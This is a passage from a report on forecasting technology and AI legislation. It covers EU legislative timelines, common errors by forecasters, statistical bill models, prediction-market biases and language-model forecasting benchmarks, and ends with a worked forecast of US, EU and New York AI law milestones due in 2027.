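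### What lengthens EU lawmaking

In Bressanelli and colleagues' data, adopted files took 21 months on average, and one in ten took more than three years. The DMA and the DSA were close to that average, taking 21 and 22 months to reach signature. The GDPR and the AI Act were among the slowest tenth, so any forecast that applied the average to them was bound to be too early.

Forecasters could partly have predicted, on the day of the proposal, how long a law would take. Files take longer if they are complex (measured by the number of introductory paragraphs), extend the EU's powers, or receive newspaper coverage. Responses to a crisis go faster. The GDPR and the AI Act had most of the slowing features, but so, arguably, did the DMA and the DSA, so these features alone would not have separated the slow laws from the fast ones.

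*Time to Decide* (Toshkov and Rasmussen, 2012) measured how long files spent in the stage before Parliament's first vote. Among all files from 1999 to 2009, those that ended in an early deal spent only about a month longer in this stage than those that went to a second reading, and that gap disappeared after accounting for a general slowdown after 2004. Among 45 prominent and disputed files, early deals took 55% longer, or more than six extra months. An average for all files is therefore a poor guide to how long a law that is in the news will take.

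Disagreement is the obvious cause of delay, but researchers have had trouble measuring it. Koenig (2007) treated the time a file takes as a sign of conflict and tried to measure governments' positions directly. *Ideological congruency and decision-making speed* (Klüver and Sagarzazu, 2013) found that a wider ideological gap between the EU institutions slows lawmaking, but Bressanelli and colleagues found no significant effect of the distance between Parliament and the Council.

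Voting rules have a clearer effect on how long legislation takes. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) covers directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. In the late 1970s, proposals that governments could pass by majority vote took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. Codecision, the forerunner of today's ordinary legislative procedure, let Parliament reject a law and lengthened the process by 174%.

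Golub also attributed a slowdown after 1979 to Margaret Thatcher's arrival as British prime minister. Toshkov and Rasmussen object to this kind of inference because a variable marking the years since she took office also captures anything else that changed then. *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (Golub 2007) later argued that methodological problems made the conclusions of four earlier studies of decision speed unreliable. The findings on workload are contradictory. In 1999 Golub found that a larger backlog went with faster decisions, but *Time is of the essence*, a more recent study, lists two papers that found the opposite, one of them by Golub himself. This literature supports adding time for a famous and disputed file, but gives no reliable formula for how much.

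### Deals mistaken for laws

Forecasters often underestimated how long an EU law would take to enter into force after a provisional agreement. The Digital Omnibus took under three months, the GDPR five, the DMA and the DSA seven each, the AI Act almost eight and MiCA twelve, for a median of seven. Law firms expected MiCA to take six months, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the AI Act to take five or six.

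Some forecasts avoided this error. After the DMA deal, Vestager and Freshfields were right to within a month, and most forecasts of the Omnibus were exact because everyone knew its deadline. The error is usually small, and it is the easiest to correct because the remaining steps are known and earlier laws show how long they take.

Treating a deal or a strong early vote as final passage is a much more serious mistake in forecasts about Congress than in forecasts about the EU. An EU deal nearly always survives the formal votes, but in Congress the 2022 privacy bill and the Kids Online Safety Act both failed after lopsided votes in their favour.

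### "When" before "whether"

Most forecasters of the ePrivacy Regulation argued about its date and assumed it would pass. That assumption adds little error across many EU files. Bressanelli and colleagues counted 2,201 files that became law between 1999 and 2024 and 260 that were withdrawn or rejected, a failure rate of about one in ten. Giving every file a 100% chance would have produced an average Brier score of 0.11, only slightly worse than the 0.09 from giving each 89%. The mistaken assumption still hurt companies that had prepared for the ePrivacy Regulation. In Congress, where fewer than one bill in fifty is enacted, giving every bill a 100% chance would have produced an average score of about 0.98.

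Research suggests that experts are often overconfident that change will happen. For *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts over about twenty years. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, reports that these experts predicted change too often and the status quo too rarely, and that education and popularity raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Tetlock found that the best predictor of accuracy was how experts thought. Those who weighed competing views and doubted grand theories did better than those who applied one big idea everywhere.

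In Congress the status quo is no new law, so the sponsors and specialists who were hopeful in 2019 and 2022 fit Tetlock's finding. The EU fits less well because most proposals there pass. Forecasters were right to expect change there but wrong about its pace.

Donaldson and colleagues also ran their own test, in a paper for a public policy course at Hamilton College. They searched for predictive phrases in samples of columns and television appearances, from September 2007 to December 2008, by 26 columnists, politicians and other regular guests on American Sunday talk shows. They rated how certain each of the 472 predictions sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, and checked whether it came true. Six of the 26 people did significantly better than a coin toss, four did worse, and the other 16 were indistinguishable from chance.

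People with law degrees were less accurate, which is relevant because many forecasts of technology law come from law firms. But the sample covers a single election season, and most of the predictions were not about legislation. Liberals were also more accurate than conservatives, perhaps only because their candidate won in 2008. Conditional predictions came true less often, which is weak evidence against conditional forecasts such as the one Freshfields made about ePrivacy, though a reader of that forecast could at least see when its condition had failed.

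### Start dates treated as fixed

Advisers treated the start dates of the AI Act's high-risk rules and of Colorado's 2024 law as settled, but both dates changed. Of eleven laws whose start dates have arrived or changed, six kept their original dates: the GDPR, the DMA, the DSA, MiCA, California's SB 53 and the Illinois law on AI in employment. Legislators moved all or part of the schedule for the AI Act, the Colorado law, California's AI Transparency Act and the RAISE Act, and the US government did not enforce the TikTok deadline.

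Dates moved for four of the six AI laws and one of the five others. AI laws may be more prone to such changes because they depend on technical standards that do not exist yet. But all four changes came between August 2025 and July 2026, after the political mood had turned against AI regulation in Washington and Brussels. They may share a common cause, which would make them weaker evidence than four independent cases.

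Whether these errors fit Tetlock's finding depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is the scheduled start date, the errors seem to contradict the finding, because the forecasters expected the date to stay the same and it changed. But for a company that has never had to assess its hiring software for discrimination, the status quo is having no such duty, so the forecasters who said the duty would begin on time were predicting change.

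### Pessimism before a deadline that held

Doubt was often strongest shortly before negotiators succeeded. Zenner gave the AI Act a 50-50 chance about six weeks before the deal. Talks on the Digital Omnibus collapsed nine days before they produced an agreement. The GENIUS Act lost its first Senate vote eleven days before it won the second.

The second student experiment offers a reason. Sixty-two of the students had an external deadline for their coursework, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days on average and took 11.0, but 81% met the deadline. Their finishing dates correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), while their predictions did so only weakly (0.23). If legislators work in the same way, it is normal for a file to look unfinished a few weeks before its deadline.

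However, many deadlines in Congress passed with nothing done. The privacy bill of 2022 and the Kids Online Safety Act both expired at the end of a Congress, and the doubters were right about the CLARITY Act's vote in September 2026. In the EU cases, both sides had a negotiating position and stood to lose by missing the date, whereas opponents of a Senate bill can win by waiting. That difference is easier to see afterwards, and people remember the last-minute negotiations that end in a deal, so Zenner's 50% may have been a good forecast.

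### Odds that follow the news

Polymarket's price for the CLARITY Act halved in three days in February 2026, and in July it jumped on news of a White House deal that did not last. In Colorado, one failed attempt at revision in May 2025 similarly convinced several forecasters without a market that the original start date would hold. Kahneman and Tversky explained the planning fallacy by people's tendency to focus on the details of a case and neglect the record of similar cases. The same tendency may explain these errors, because news consists almost entirely of such details.

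Traders were right to react to Newsom's doubts about SB 1047, and should have reacted more to the passage of SB 53. Nobody knows the true chance on a given day, so we can't tell from a single jump whether traders overreacted. If they do overreact, their moves should tend to reverse. The July jump reversed, but the fall after the failed vote in September had not done so by early December.

### Limits of the comparison

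The seventeen rows are a small sample, and not all of them are independent. Three concern the AI Act or the law that amended it, and two concern crypto bills with the same backers. Many of the forecasters, including the lawyers who made forecasts about the GDPR, were also reading one another's work, so their forecasts were not independent either.

The table also consists mostly of famous laws. In the EU, press coverage is associated with slower passage, according to Bressanelli and colleagues, so the table probably overstates the delay of a typical EU file. Fame probably creates the opposite bias for Congress, because bills that attract betting markets have already advanced further than most, and sponsors seldom announce dates for bills that die unnoticed in committee.

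Failed forecasts are harder to find than successful ones, because a firm has a reason to mention later that it named the right month, and it can update or take down a page that was wrong. Journalists like to quote spectacular misses, so the errors most likely to disappear are probably ordinary ones of six months or a year. The Hamilton students used a better design. They chose the forecasters first, sampled what each had said, and counted both hits and misses. Applying the same method to a random sample of law firms' client alerts would give a fairer error rate than searching by the name of a well-known law.

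## Statistical models, crowds and prediction markets compared

Seventeen laws are too few to show which kind of forecaster is best. Researchers have scored statistical models on tens of thousands of bills and prediction markets on hundreds of thousands of contracts, but these records cover different events. The models forecast every bill, including the thousands that get little attention, while most market contracts concern sports and crypto prices, and the political ones are often about elections.

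### How a model forecasts a bill

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* describes a model of Congress built by John Nay, then at Vanderbilt University. He trained one language model on past bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed, to capture which words tend to appear together in each group. For a new bill, the program compares how well the two fit each sentence, combines the result with the chamber's past enactment rate, and averages over the whole text. This gives a probability of enactment based on wording alone.

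Three standard statistical methods then combine that probability with facts about the bill, such as the number of co-sponsors, whether the sponsor is in the majority party, and the sponsor's years in Congress and committee posts. A final step combines the three methods into an ensemble, weighting each by how well it did on the training data.

Nay tested the model as a real forecaster would have to use it, training it only on past Congresses. He first predicted the Congress of 2001–2003 from earlier ones, then added that Congress to the training data and predicted the next, continuing through 2013–2015. The test covered 68,863 bills, of which about 4% became law, so a forecaster who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 96% of the time but missed every law.

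Two measures are more informative than accuracy. One is the Brier score, compared with the score from assigning every bill its chamber's past enactment rate as its forecast. The other is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bill that became law above a randomly chosen bill that failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Forecast based on | Brier score at introduction | AUC at introduction | Brier score, latest text | AUC, latest text |
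|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's past rate | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.76 | 0.027 | 0.93 |
| Sponsor, committee and similar facts | 0.031 | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.96 |

On the day a bill is introduced, the full model improves on the past rate by about a sixth. With the latest text it improves by 40%, but part of that gain arises because a revised text is already a sign of progress. In the test, 87% of bills never moved and so never got a second version. Someone assessing a new bill should expect the smaller gain.

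The model also forecasts whether a numbered bill will become law, but the policy in that bill may change along the way. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, began as a short measure on housing taxes for service members. The model gave it a 23% chance at introduction, before it concerned health reform, and 60% based on its late text. The TikTok law would present the same problem because it passed inside another bill.

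In *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle used more than a million state bills collected by their employer, FiscalNote. They built separate models for each chamber, using a bill's title and official description, its sponsors, its committee and a score for how often each sponsor had got bills passed. The models predict whether a bill will reach the floor, meaning that it passes its first chamber or gets a recorded vote there. On average, 41% of bills reach the floor, ranging from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

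The models were right 86% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing the more common outcome in each state. The paper calls this an 18% improvement, but the difference is 18 percentage points. Facts about the bill and its committee gave 81% accuracy without any text or sponsor details, while titles and descriptions alone gave 73%. Adding events after introduction, such as amendments and committee votes, raised accuracy to 94%.

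These figures overstate how well anyone could forecast a state AI law. Reaching the floor is an early step, and California's SB 1047 and Virginia's 2025 AI bill both passed two chambers before governors vetoed them. Eidelman and colleagues also tested their models on held-out bills from the same pool of sessions, so the models may have learned from bills that competed in the same session as the ones they predicted. Nay avoided this problem by testing on later Congresses.

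Neither model predicts when legislation will pass. This hardly matters in a state with a fixed legislative session, but it makes the method of little use for the EU, where the timing is usually what is uncertain.

### Public and commercial bill forecasts

535.fyi publishes odds for bills in the current Congress. It multiplies the chance that a bill reaches a floor vote, the chance that it passes if it gets one, and the chance that it then gets through the other chamber and past the president. According to the site's *Track record* (2026), the developers tested the models on five Congresses between 2015 and 2024, training them only on earlier Congresses each time. The enactment forecasts scored 9 to 13% better than the base rate, and forecasts of how individual members would vote scored 66 to 76% better. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in predicting which bills leaders will bring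 to a vote. The platform competition bill failed in 2022 because leaders never held one.

Companies sell similar forecasts to lobbyists. FiscalNote estimates the probability that a bill will reach the floor in each chamber and the probability that it will pass once there. It adjusts both as time passes, even if nothing happens to the bill (Stowe, 2025, *Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote*). LexisNexis uses more than 40 factors, with separate models for Congress and each state chamber. It ignores the bill's text, so the subject affects the forecast only through the choice of committee. A frontier-model safety bill and a deepfake bill with the same sponsor and committee would presumably get much the same forecast, although legislatures have treated the two subjects very differently.

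Neither company's description includes an accuracy score, so a client can't tell how well calibrated the forecasts are. A client who tracks several hundred bills could work this out in one or two legislative sessions by saving the forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes.

### What a political price means

Crowds and prediction markets don't need a formula for weighing the evidence about a bill. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. On an exchange, anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, and the price settles where buyers and sellers balance. In principle, both methods can use facts that a statistical model of bills leaves out, such as a senator's remark the night before a vote.

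Prices on political contracts have been the least reliable on the big exchanges. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, using trades up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, the average gap between the price and how often the event happened was about 12 percentage points in politics and about two points or less in every other category. The political prices were too close to 50%. For example, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%.

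A forecaster might respond by pushing every political price away from 50%. For the CLARITY Act, applying Le's average correction for Polymarket turns the February peak of 82% into 90%, and the 13% price of 1 September into 6%. If the bill dies, the correction will have made the February forecast, already the worst, less accurate and the September forecast more accurate. Le's political contracts include many on elections, which take place on a known day and always produce a winner. A bill can stall, so there is little reason to expect the same correction to suit both.

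Prices are also less accurate for distant events. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared the accuracy of Polymarket prices by how long each contract had left to run.

| Time left | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 0.032 |
| 30 to 60 days | 0.063 |
| 60 to 120 days | 0.085 |
| 120 to 180 days | 0.086 |
| More than 180 days | 0.107 |

Only the trend in these scores is informative. The researchers kept only markets in which one side had stayed at 90% or more for a week and had not later reversed sharply, so they left out many of the market's worst errors. A typical contract on a contested bill, six months from its deadline, would score much worse than 0.107.

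More trading does not guarantee a better price. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. PredictIt, a small exchange that had limited each trader to $850 per position, favoured the right outcome in 93% of its markets. This shows that a market can pick winners well without large sums, but the measure doesn't account for how confident the prices were, so it can't be compared with a Brier score.

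### Long shots, locked money and thin trading

Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Buyers who paid less than ten cents a contract and held it to the end would have lost about 19 cents of every dollar spent, though the margin of error includes zero. Giving each contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6 cents, and first grouping related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, turned it into a gain of 4 cents. Politics and crypto showed the bias under both of the main methods, but sports did not.

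The effect is small for someone reading the odds on a bill. If buyers lose 19% on average, a contract priced at 5% should pay off about 4% of the time.

Money locked up in a long contract has a similar effect. Even a trader who is certain that a bill will fail will pay less than a dollar for a "no" share that pays a dollar at settlement, because the money could earn interest elsewhere in the meantime. Gebele and Matthes give the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where "no" traded at about 96 cents for months. They estimated that traders wanted a yearly return of 3.1% to 6.9% for waiting, depending on the method.

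At their middle estimate of 4.4% a year, a guaranteed dollar due in ten months is worth about 96.5 cents. In February, "yes" on the CLARITY Act could therefore have traded at 3 or 4 cents even if every trader had been sure the bill would fail. By 10 October, when "yes" traded at 5 cents, waiting could explain only about one cent of the price. The discount for waiting overlaps with the long-shot bias, because a lower price for the likely outcome makes the unlikely one look expensive. The two corrections should therefore not be added together. Kalshi pays interest on traders' balances, and its near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar.

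Neither distortion is large enough to put a bill with almost no chance of passing at 82%. Errors of that size come from traders misjudging the politics, or from too few people trading. The median Kalshi contract in Le's data had 47 trades over its lifetime, and the median political contract had 127. Some of the Manifold markets on AI bills had 13 traders or fewer. With so little activity, a quoted price may be days old. A large trade is little reassurance, because political prices on Kalshi were less accurate in trades of more than 100 contracts than in single-contract trades. Le did not find a reliable effect of this kind on Polymarket.

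The last problem is deciding which bets won. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours. A challenge can lead to a vote on UMA, the outside system Polymarket uses to decide outcomes. Traders therefore have to forecast both the event and how other people will interpret the rule, as with Kalshi's contract on a Senate vote on the CLARITY Act.

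### Language models as forecasters

A language model can give a probability for any bill within minutes, including the thousands that no market lists. The better systems search the news, split the question into smaller ones, and average the answers of several models.

On general questions, AI systems have likely caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test. On questions taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's site, the Cassi system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

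Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads could be due to chance. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an earlier summary of such tests, placed the bots close to Metaculus's ordinary crowd and behind its professionals.

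Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, objects to the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute concedes that its adjustment for this grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions that had resolved when it was written were mostly the ones with the nearest deadlines. Parity on those questions is weak evidence of parity on a bill with a year to run.

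Nobody has clearly beaten the market price. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions had scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None was reliably better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The market price is therefore hard to improve on for a bill with a busy market, but other bills have no such price to copy.

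There is much less evidence on legislation alone. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested language models on 99 AI bills with known outcomes, 38 of which had been adopted. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly.

| What the forecast used | Balanced accuracy |
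|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
| A language model reading the bill | 0.80 |
| The same, plus dated events before the decision | 0.89 |
| Several model agents combined | 0.96 |

A rule that did not use the bills' contents made better forecasts than a language model given their text. Federal AI bills almost always fail, and the model gave that too little weight, even when the researchers added a hint about past enactment rates. Adding earlier events helped only for the minority of bills that had any on record. The 0.96 figure is unreliable because most of the bills were decided before the models finished training, so the outcomes may have been in the training data. The sample also has a far higher share of successful bills than is normal for AI legislation, and a test at the usual rates could rank the methods differently.

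*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without access to news on 3,000 Polymarket questions. Four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. On the 64 political questions, they scored between 0.165 and 0.219. Newer and larger Claude models did no better than the others. The models and the method are now behind current practice, so the study mainly shows how little a model can predict from the wording of a question alone.

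Metaculus's standard prompt for bots includes the advice that good forecasters lean toward the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for bills in Congress and most state bills, but it would push the forecast the wrong way for an EU proposal on which Parliament and the Council have each adopted a position. In the spring tournament, the bots trailed the professionals on yes-or-no questions and led on numerical ones, though Metaculus warned that the samples were small, with only 21 numerical questions. Questions about when a law will take effect resemble numerical ones, so language models may be more useful for forecasting those dates than for forecasting whether a bill will pass.

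### Which method for which question

The published scores cannot be ranked directly because each method was tested on different events. The next table compares each score with the score a base-rate forecast would have received on the same events.

| Forecast | Events | Brier score | Base rate's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nay's model at introduction | Bills in Congress, 2001–2015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 17% |
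| 535.fyi in backtests | Bills in Congress, 2015–2024 | not given | not given | 9 to 13% |
| Claude models without news | Polymarket questions | 0.183 to 0.192 | about 0.216 | 11 to 15% |
| Kalshi prices | Political contracts | 0.119 | 0.242 | 51% |

Nay's model and the Claude models improve on the base rate by about the same amount, although Nay's raw Brier score is six times better. Kalshi's large improvement comes partly from trades made in the last days or hours, when much of the outcome was already visible, whereas Nay's figure is for the day of introduction. The order in the last column therefore depends more on when the forecasts were made than on skill.

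For a new or obscure bill, it is sensible to start with the base rate for its legislature and adjust it with a statistical model. If no model is available, the sponsor's party and the committee can be used instead, since both were useful predictors in the models. A language model with access to news can then look for events that change the estimate. For a well-known bill with an active market, the market price is a better starting point, provided the reader checks the contract's wording and deadline. A forecaster with a specific reason to disagree, such as a count of senators, should still say so. Such a forecaster would have made the CLARITY Act's February price more accurate.

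None of these methods has a useful record of forecasting the date of an EU law. The best guide is still the intervals from earlier laws, such as the seven months from a deal to entry into force. The methods also lack a useful record on the questions that cost companies the most in 2025 and 2026, such as whether legislators would postpone a start date or rewrite a law before it applied. Bill models don't forecast what happens after enactment, and the crowd sites posted few questions about it.

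A fair comparison would take every bill that had cleared a committee by a certain day, record each method's probability that day, and later check those probabilities against the outcomes. The first opportunity will come soon, when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and 535.fyi settles its forecasts for all remaining bills. But the site plans to score only its last forecast for each bill, which for a stalled bill will be close to 0% whatever the June forecast was. A useful comparison would use the June forecasts and the market prices from the same week.

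## A worked forecast of AI law milestones due in 2027

On 6 December 2026 three AI law milestones were still open. Congress had until the end of 2027 to enact a law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, if the deadline is 31 December of that year. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 December 2027, and New York's RAISE Act on 1 January 2027. Running the same procedure on each gives these estimates:

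| Event | Chance | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal frontier AI law by 31 December 2027 | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| EU high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027 as now written | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| RAISE Act duties start on 1 January 2027 unchanged | 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 |

### The steps

1. Write resolution criteria: the deadline, the official record that settles the question, and the near misses that don't count.
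2. Choose comparable laws and work out how often the event happened to them.
3. List the stages that remain, estimate the chance of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply.
4. Check the calendar for elections, session ends and changes of chair.
5. Discount official dates by the errors of earlier official dates.
6. Compare the result with any crowd forecast or market price, converted to the same deadline.
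7. State a probability, and the news that would change it.

In step 3, the chance of each stage has to be estimated as if the earlier stages had succeeded. A frontier AI bill that had won 60 votes in the Senate would have many Republican supporters, so President Trump would be more likely to sign it than his general opposition to regulation suggests. Multiplying today's odds for every stage will give too low a figure.

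### The monthly chance

If an event could happen in any month, with the same chance m each time, its chance over n months is

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If an event has a steady 3% chance of happening each month, the chance that it doesn't happen within a year is 0.97¹² = 0.69, so the chance that it does is 31%. Adding 3% twelve times gives 36%, which is too high because it counts a chance in December even if the event already happened in March. The formula m = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) gives the monthly chance m from the chance P over n months, which helps convert a market price with one deadline into a forecast for another.

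Most legislatures don't pass laws at a steady rate. A state bill's monthly chance falls to zero when the session ends (unless it carries over), and Congress passes many of its laws in the closing weeks. In those cases, a forecast needs a separate chance for each month. Suppose a bill has a 1% chance in each of eleven months and 20% in the twelfth, when leaders assemble a year-end package. Its chance for the year is 28%. A steady rate of about 2.7% a month gives the same total, but if the bill hasn't passed by the start of the last month, the steady rate gives it only a 3% chance, compared with 20% in the month-by-month forecast.

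### A federal frontier AI law

The question resolves Yes if, between 6 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, a bill becomes law that puts at least one binding safety duty on developers of frontier models, such as testing, incident reporting, an outside audit or a licence. The duty need not have started by then, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after enactment. A provision inside a larger act counts. Like the RAND Forecasting Initiative's 2025 question, this one excludes executive orders, agency rules under existing law, research funding and general technology laws. It also excludes laws on a single use of AI, such as deepfakes.

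A bill can become law without the president's signature. Accrue's *Which bills will become law in 2026?* reproduces market rules that count such a bill but not one that dies by pocket veto, when the president leaves it unsigned after Congress has adjourned. Kalshi settles its contracts on enacted bills from Congress.gov and ignores revisions made after a contract expires. The criteria should therefore use the date of enactment and allow a few weeks for Congress.gov to be updated.

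The base rate depends heavily on which bills are treated as comparable, which is a judgment. Thirteen well-known attempts at US technology laws have ended since 2019: three on privacy, four on crypto before 2025, and one each on platform competition, children's safety, a moratorium on state AI laws, TikTok, intimate images and stablecoins. The last three, or 23% of the total, became law. But each attempt had up to two years, and this question covers little more than the first year of the next Congress. First years produced 12% of the public laws of 2023–2024 and 25% of those of 2013–2014. Applying those shares to the 23% gives 3% to 6%. But two of the three successes passed in a first year, 2025, and using that share instead gives 15%.

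The stages start again on 3 January, when every pending bill expires and Democrats take control of both chambers.

| Stage, by the end of 2027 | Chance, given the stage before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves a frontier AI bill | 85% | Judgment; House committees approved eleven AI bills in summer 2026 |
| The House passes it | 70% | Judgment; Democratic leaders will control the floor |
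| The Senate passes the same text | 20% | Judgment; normally needs 60 votes |
| Trump signs it | 75% | Judgment |
| All four | 9% | Arithmetic |

Congress could also skip most of these stages by attaching a provision to the annual defence bill or another must-pass package. Multiplying a 10% chance that leaders include one, a 60% chance that it survives the negotiations and a 95% chance that Trump signs the package gives about 6%. With another 1% for the last weeks of the current Congress, the total is about 15%.

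Every probability in that table is a guess, and changing one of them can change the result by a factor of ten. Saxena found in September that none of the eleven bills approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Estimating the House stage from that record, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, gives 8% instead of 70% and lowers the four-stage route from 9% to 1%. The 8% seems too low for 2027, because those bills had had only weeks to get a vote, in a Republican House shortly before an election. With the House stage back at 70%, raising the Senate stage from 20% to 60% raises the route to 27%.

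The probability for the Senate stage is so low because a bill that doesn't pre-empt state laws is harder to win 60 votes for, although it is easier to pass in a Democratic House. When Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, its five original cosponsors included another Republican, Scott Franklin, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described uniform national standards as one of its aims. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte's name is no longer on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the absence of pre-emption from all three current proposals a "remarkable shift" and note that only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

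Trump's position is also unclear. Roll Call described him in September as still opposed to regulation, but Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise his administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. That could make him more willing to sign a law, but it could equally let Republicans say a law is unnecessary.

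Earlier doubts that Congress would act on AI have held up. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025 and concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, September 2026) judged the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut", and no frontier AI law passed before the elections. Sponsors' own dates deserve little weight, since sponsors of privacy, AI and crypto bills have missed nearly all of theirs.

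The available crowd estimates are old and were made for different deadlines. The last column converts each one to a probability for the 13 months from 6 December 2026, assuming the chance is the same every month.

| Estimate | Event and deadline | Chance | Per month | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2025 | Safety checks required, by January 2029 | 35% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Same | 25% | 0.7% | 9% |
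| Polymarket, 14 May 2026 | AI safety bill enacted, by end of 2026 | 28% | 4.2% | 43% |
| Polymarket, 3 June 2026 | Same | 9% | 1.4% | 16% |

The August figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). Both Metaculus figures are probably too high for this question, since an executive order or a regulation would also count. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* gives the June price. A fall from 28% to 9% in under three weeks shows how much the converted figure depends on the date used. All four figures predate the alarm in Congress over AI that September and the Democrats' victory in November.

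One market has nearly the right deadline. Mantic's *When will a national law be in force in the US* shows a tiny play-money market with a 64% chance of a national safety law being in force before 2028. Its figures for 2029 and 2030 were 69% and 66%, but the chance can't fall as the deadline moves later, so the market deserves no weight.

The estimate of 15% is close to the converted June price, though that agreement may be luck. A Senate bill with ten Republican cosponsors would raise the estimate to about 30%, and a public request from Trump for a licensing law might do the same. If neither chamber has passed a frontier bill by the August recess, the estimate should fall to about 7%, nearly all of it from the chance that a bill passes in a year-end package.

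### The EU's high-risk date

This question resolves Yes if the AI Act's high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education, begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and no amending law in force by then has changed the date or removed a listed use. New guidance doesn't count as a change, and neither does a shortage of national authorities, because a rule can apply before anyone is ready to enforce it. The Official Journal is the source for resolving the question.

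Of eleven technology laws whose start dates have arrived or changed, six (55%) kept their original dates. But 2 December 2027 is already a replacement date, and only one of four earlier replacement dates held. California's AI Transparency Act kept its second date, but Colorado repealed its AI Act before the second date arrived, Trump extended the TikTok deadline several times, and the EU postponed its deforestation law again in 2025. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, to allow for the small sample, raises the rate from 25% to 33%. The base rate is therefore somewhere between 33% and 55%, based on very few cases.

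A statutory date arrives unless the law is changed, so it is easier to multiply the probabilities of the stages a change must pass through than to estimate the chance that the date holds.

| Stage of a change | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes a new date or narrower coverage in time | 45% | Judgment |
| Parliament and the Council put the change into force before 2 December | 75% | Judgment, guided by two measured precedents |
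| Both | 34% | Arithmetic |

The Digital Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and the 2025 postponement of sustainability rules took seven weeks from proposal to publication. At the pace of the Omnibus, the Commission would have to make a proposal by 27 March 2027. At the faster pace, it could wait until mid-October, but the proposal would have to change little except dates. Lithuania chairs the Council in the first half of the year and Greece in the second, so a spring proposal would probably carry over from one presidency to the next.

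Given these dates, the forecast also shouldn't assume a constant monthly chance that the Commission proposes a delay. A proposal becomes more likely as the rules approach and the gaps in the standards become obvious, but after October it would come too late. If the Commission has proposed nothing by then, the chance that the date holds should be above 95%.

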